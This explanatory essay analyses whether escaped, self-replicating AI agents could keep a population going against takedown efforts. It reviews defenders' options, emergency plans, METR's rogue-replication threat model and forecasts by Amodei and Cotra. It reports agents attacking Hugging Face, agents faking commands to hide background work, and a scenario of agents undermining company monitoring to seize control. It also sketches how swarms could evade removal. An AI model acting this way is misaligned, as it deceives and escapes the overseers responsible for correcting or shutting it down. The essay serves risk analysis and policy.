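An agent is also harder to hide on a machine than ordinary malware. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says a swarm of agents has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A conventional botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, whereas the swarm has to use a company's model, which the company can cut off, or pay for the processors to run an open one.

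The constraint Lee describes is real, but it is weaker than the quotation suggests. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point in July, but they were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI connected them with the attack. Attackers who use open-weight models don't always have to pay for compute, since the prototype worm from Toronto and Cambridge ran its model on the computers it infected. The owner of an infected computer might notice that its GPU was busy, but that would constrain an attacker less than having to pay for compute.

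A swarm could also avoid needing as much compute by writing ordinary malware. Sabin describes a worm that researchers at the security company Calif built with help from AI models. It could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking a link. Such a worm doesn't need a language model on each device, so Amodei's botnet could consist mostly of devices infected with ordinary malware, directed by a much smaller number of agents running elsewhere. If those agents were cut off, the devices would still be infected, though there might be nobody controlling them, much as with Conficker.

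The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that removal times could vary enormously. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded lasted about an hour on a library with automatic defences, while Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest break-in. Neither case involved a running copy of an agent, so they can't be used to estimate d, but they suggest that an average removal time would be misleading. If most copies disappear within hours and a few stay for months on machines that nobody checks, those few could keep the population going.

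### What defenders can do

Several groups would share the work of removing copies, and each sees only part of the population.

| Who | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model companies | Monitor hosted agents and close their accounts | They can't recall weights that people have downloaded |
| Hosting companies | Look for unexplained model-running and shut down machines | Each sees only its own servers |
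| Exchanges, banks and stablecoin issuers | Freeze accounts and some coins | They can't freeze most cryptocurrency in self-held wallets |
| Owners of computers and networks | Fix known weaknesses and remove intruders | Many don't have the staff or don't notice |
| Governments | Order shutdowns, seize servers and funds, and warn the public | Their powers mostly end at the border |

Hosting companies probably matter most in stopping agents that run on rented servers, because only they can see what is running across many customers' servers. For hijacked machines, the owners matter more, and their ability to defend against attacks varies widely. Ortutay notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to install fixes.

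Action by one group can also shift the problem to another. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some malicious users switched to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards. The switch still helps defenders if the open model is less capable, but someone other than Anthropic then has to take the next step in stopping those users.

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud providers, platforms and governments can make self-sustaining agents less common but can't prevent them from existing, since agents can spread across providers and countries. Their own inequality, however, suggests that defenders can eventually eliminate a population if they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear. Anyone with the software could still start a new population the next day, so Qu and colleagues are right that defenders can't rule out such agents for good.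 The defenders' work would then resemble controlling a disease that keeps arriving from abroad, which is expensive but very different from losing control of an epidemic.

All of these measures depend on someone knowing that the agents exist. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public learned of the July attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No policy at the time for managing the risks of leading models would have required them to tell even the government. If a company didn't disclose that agents had escaped, hosting companies and network owners wouldn't know what to look for, and the takedown rate would stay low while removal is easiest.

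### Plans for an emergency

Researchers have done far more work on preventing a loss of control than on responding to one. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for the period after an AI system has begun operating outside anyone's control. It covers response, which means containing and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an uncontrolled system does less damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) gives governments and developers some responsibility before an incident occurs, and recommends stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design.

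RAND, the American policy research organisation that published that report, has also rehearsed such an emergency. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. This is a serious problem because an attack by runaway agents could look like one by a foreign government, and retaliating against that government would make it harder to get its help in shutting the agents down.

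Vermeer, also at RAND, examined the most extreme options in November 2025. The paper considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach, against a rogue AI spread around the world:

- Detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics over a wide area.
- Shutting down the global internet.
- Releasing specialised AI tools to counter the rogue AI.

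Shutting down the internet or setting off an electromagnetic pulse would do enormous harm to the people these measures were meant to protect, and both fit the problem poorly. A shutdown would interrupt copying and earning, but copies on machines that still had power could resume when the connection returned. A pulse strong enough to destroy the agents' computers would also destroy many of the computers that defenders, hospitals and power companies rely on. Specialised AI is more proportionate, but a program that spreads through other people's computers to remove another program would also need to be controlled.

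Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, which defenders would try first against a few thousand copies. Judging by the arithmetic above, these measures could be enough if people acted early. The extreme options become relevant only if local measures fail.

### METR's threat model

METR made this scenario a separate threat model in November 2024 and called it "rogue replication". A year later, in a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described it as AI systems being able to acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and to evade attempts to shut them down. A population that spread quickly but lost its machines within a week would not qualify. In 2024, METR considered hidden groups of agents hard for authorities to shut down, so hiding would keep d low in the growth formula.

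METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not rely on a special test of replication. It used time horizons to judge whether OpenAI's models could become capable of replication within six months:

1. METR measured the model's horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes.
2. It extended the past trend under pessimistic assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought that most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours.
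3. It judged that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of what rogue replication requires.

METR added that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. It gave the example of agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Fraud investigators and police would also work against an independent agent. METR therefore considered rogue replication very unlikely in that period.

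That reassurance no longer holds, because GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is twice the limit METR used. METR didn't say what horizon would be long enough, so passing 20 hours removes a reason for confidence without showing that agents can now do it. The argument about real-world conditions has held up better. OpenLife's agents failed to earn a living, though they used weaker models than the best now available.

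By using time horizon as a general measure, METR avoids testing every skill separately, and an agent that can't finish long tasks is unlikely to manage a population of copies. But time horizons are measured on tasks where no one is trying to stop the agent. Two agents with the same horizon could differ greatly in how well they avoid fraud checks or keep control of a hijacked machine, so the measure is more useful for ruling out replication than for warning of it once horizons are long.

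### The forecast of six to twelve months

Amodei fears, for two reasons, that a swarm could take over the internet between March and September 2027. He believes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He also sees the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of what such a swarm would be willing to do. The attack did little economic damage, but he thinks that more capable agents with similar inclinations could have caused a catastrophe.

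This is a reasonable argument that the danger is growing, but it doesn't establish how large the disaster would be or when it would happen. Faster progress makes next year's agents better at attack, but many defenders will have the same models. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen. The forecast's wording, "could be capable", is a weaker claim than that a takeover is likely. Amodei offers the forecast to support a slowdown that would give companies and outside evaluators time to make models safer.

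Cotra fears a different sequence of events, in which agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents worked in far larger groups and on longer projects than in the cheating known six months earlier, and they were more willing to deceive. In about 7 percent of the transcripts Cotra's team studied, an agent faked commands, appearing to run one while running another in the background. If these tendencies grew by as much again, Cotra thinks, agents might try very hard to keep such an operation going.

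From there, in Cotra's account, the agents could weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of how it developed AI, and eventually hard power if governments and armies had come to depend on its systems. Cotra's forecast for February 2027 covers only the ability to set up the hidden operation. Cotra considers the later steps plausible but gives no date for them.

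Cotra's scenario avoids most of the obstacles described so far because the company would supply the compute. Agents that compromised the company's monitoring could also lower the takedown rate directly. But they would depend on one owner, which could shut down the whole operation once it understood what was happening. No single owner could shut down Amodei's botnet, but it would have to survive removal attempts by a very large number of owners.

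METR's assessment from early 2026 gives Cotra's forecast some support. METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. For the forecast to come true, agents would have to get better at making these deployments robust within about a year, at a time when they have been improving quickly at most technical work. Companies' monitoring would also have to fail to keep up.

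Security specialists mostly objected to Amodei's phrase "entire internet". Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it is many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the idea and reality. Sabin adds that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test in which their safety filters were off. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, but tests can still be dangerous, and companies have to run them on their newest models.

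Thickstun told Ortutay that a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate themselves on other systems. He said a model shut down in one place could then appear in Russia. Palisade had published such evidence four months earlier, showing an open-weight model copying itself from country to country. But that model was small enough to run on a single server, so Thickstun's point about the hardware that leading models need is still valid. That point doesn't apply to a swarm that stays in its developer's data centre and spreads ordinary malware.

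Others in the security industry consider the damage plausible even if the takeover isn't. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. A single supplier has already caused damage on that scale by accident. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks worldwide, as Ortutay recalls.

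Amodei's forecast combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that agents could cause enormous damage in a few days by attacking the right supplier, which could happen even if defenders removed every agent within a week. The second is that agents could form a persistent botnet across the internet, which would require them to keep taking over machines faster than owners recover them, including machines at companies with strong security teams. The summer's events make the first claim much easier to believe than the second, because the agents got into systems quickly but nobody saw them survive a determined effort to remove them.

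### What company policies say

AI companies once treated autonomous replication as a warning threshold in its own right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties the company's precautions to its models' abilities. In the first version, from September 2023, autonomous replication was one of the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that version 2.0, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and that version 3.0 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

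Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, saying it was keeping what had worked and making improvements where necessary. By the end of May, it had issued three more versions. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's tests, also came out in February. Replication therefore stopped being one of the thresholds just as models were becoming good at an important part of it.

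OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It moved autonomous replication and adaptation from its tracked categories, which can affect whether it releases a model, to its research categories. OpenAI says these could pose a risk of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It said it was developing threat models and more advanced tests for them. The research categories also include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, both of which an independent agent would need.

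These changes have a sensible rationale. Copying a model to another computer harms nobody by itself, and a model that could support a spreading population would probably also be good at hacking or AI research, which OpenAI still tracks, so a separate threshold might add little. But safeguards against hacking mainly stop customers from misusing a model, and may not address agents that have left the company's control. A company that doesn't test for replication could also miss when an escape would become much harder to reverse. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds don't cover open-weight models from other developers, which for now are the kind most able to keep running on their own.

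Newer policies tend to use a broader term, "loss of control". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines it as risks from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model evading its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A population of agents on machines OpenAI couldn't reach would clearly fit this definition. A single agent that stole cryptocurrency during a test and stopped when told to might also fit, even though it would be easy to remove.

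The term also appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Apollo Research warns that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what the term means in practice. For a spreading agent, the growth condition suggests two more specific measures: how quickly the agent can set up working copies on machines it has to find for itself, and how long those copies last when people try to remove them.
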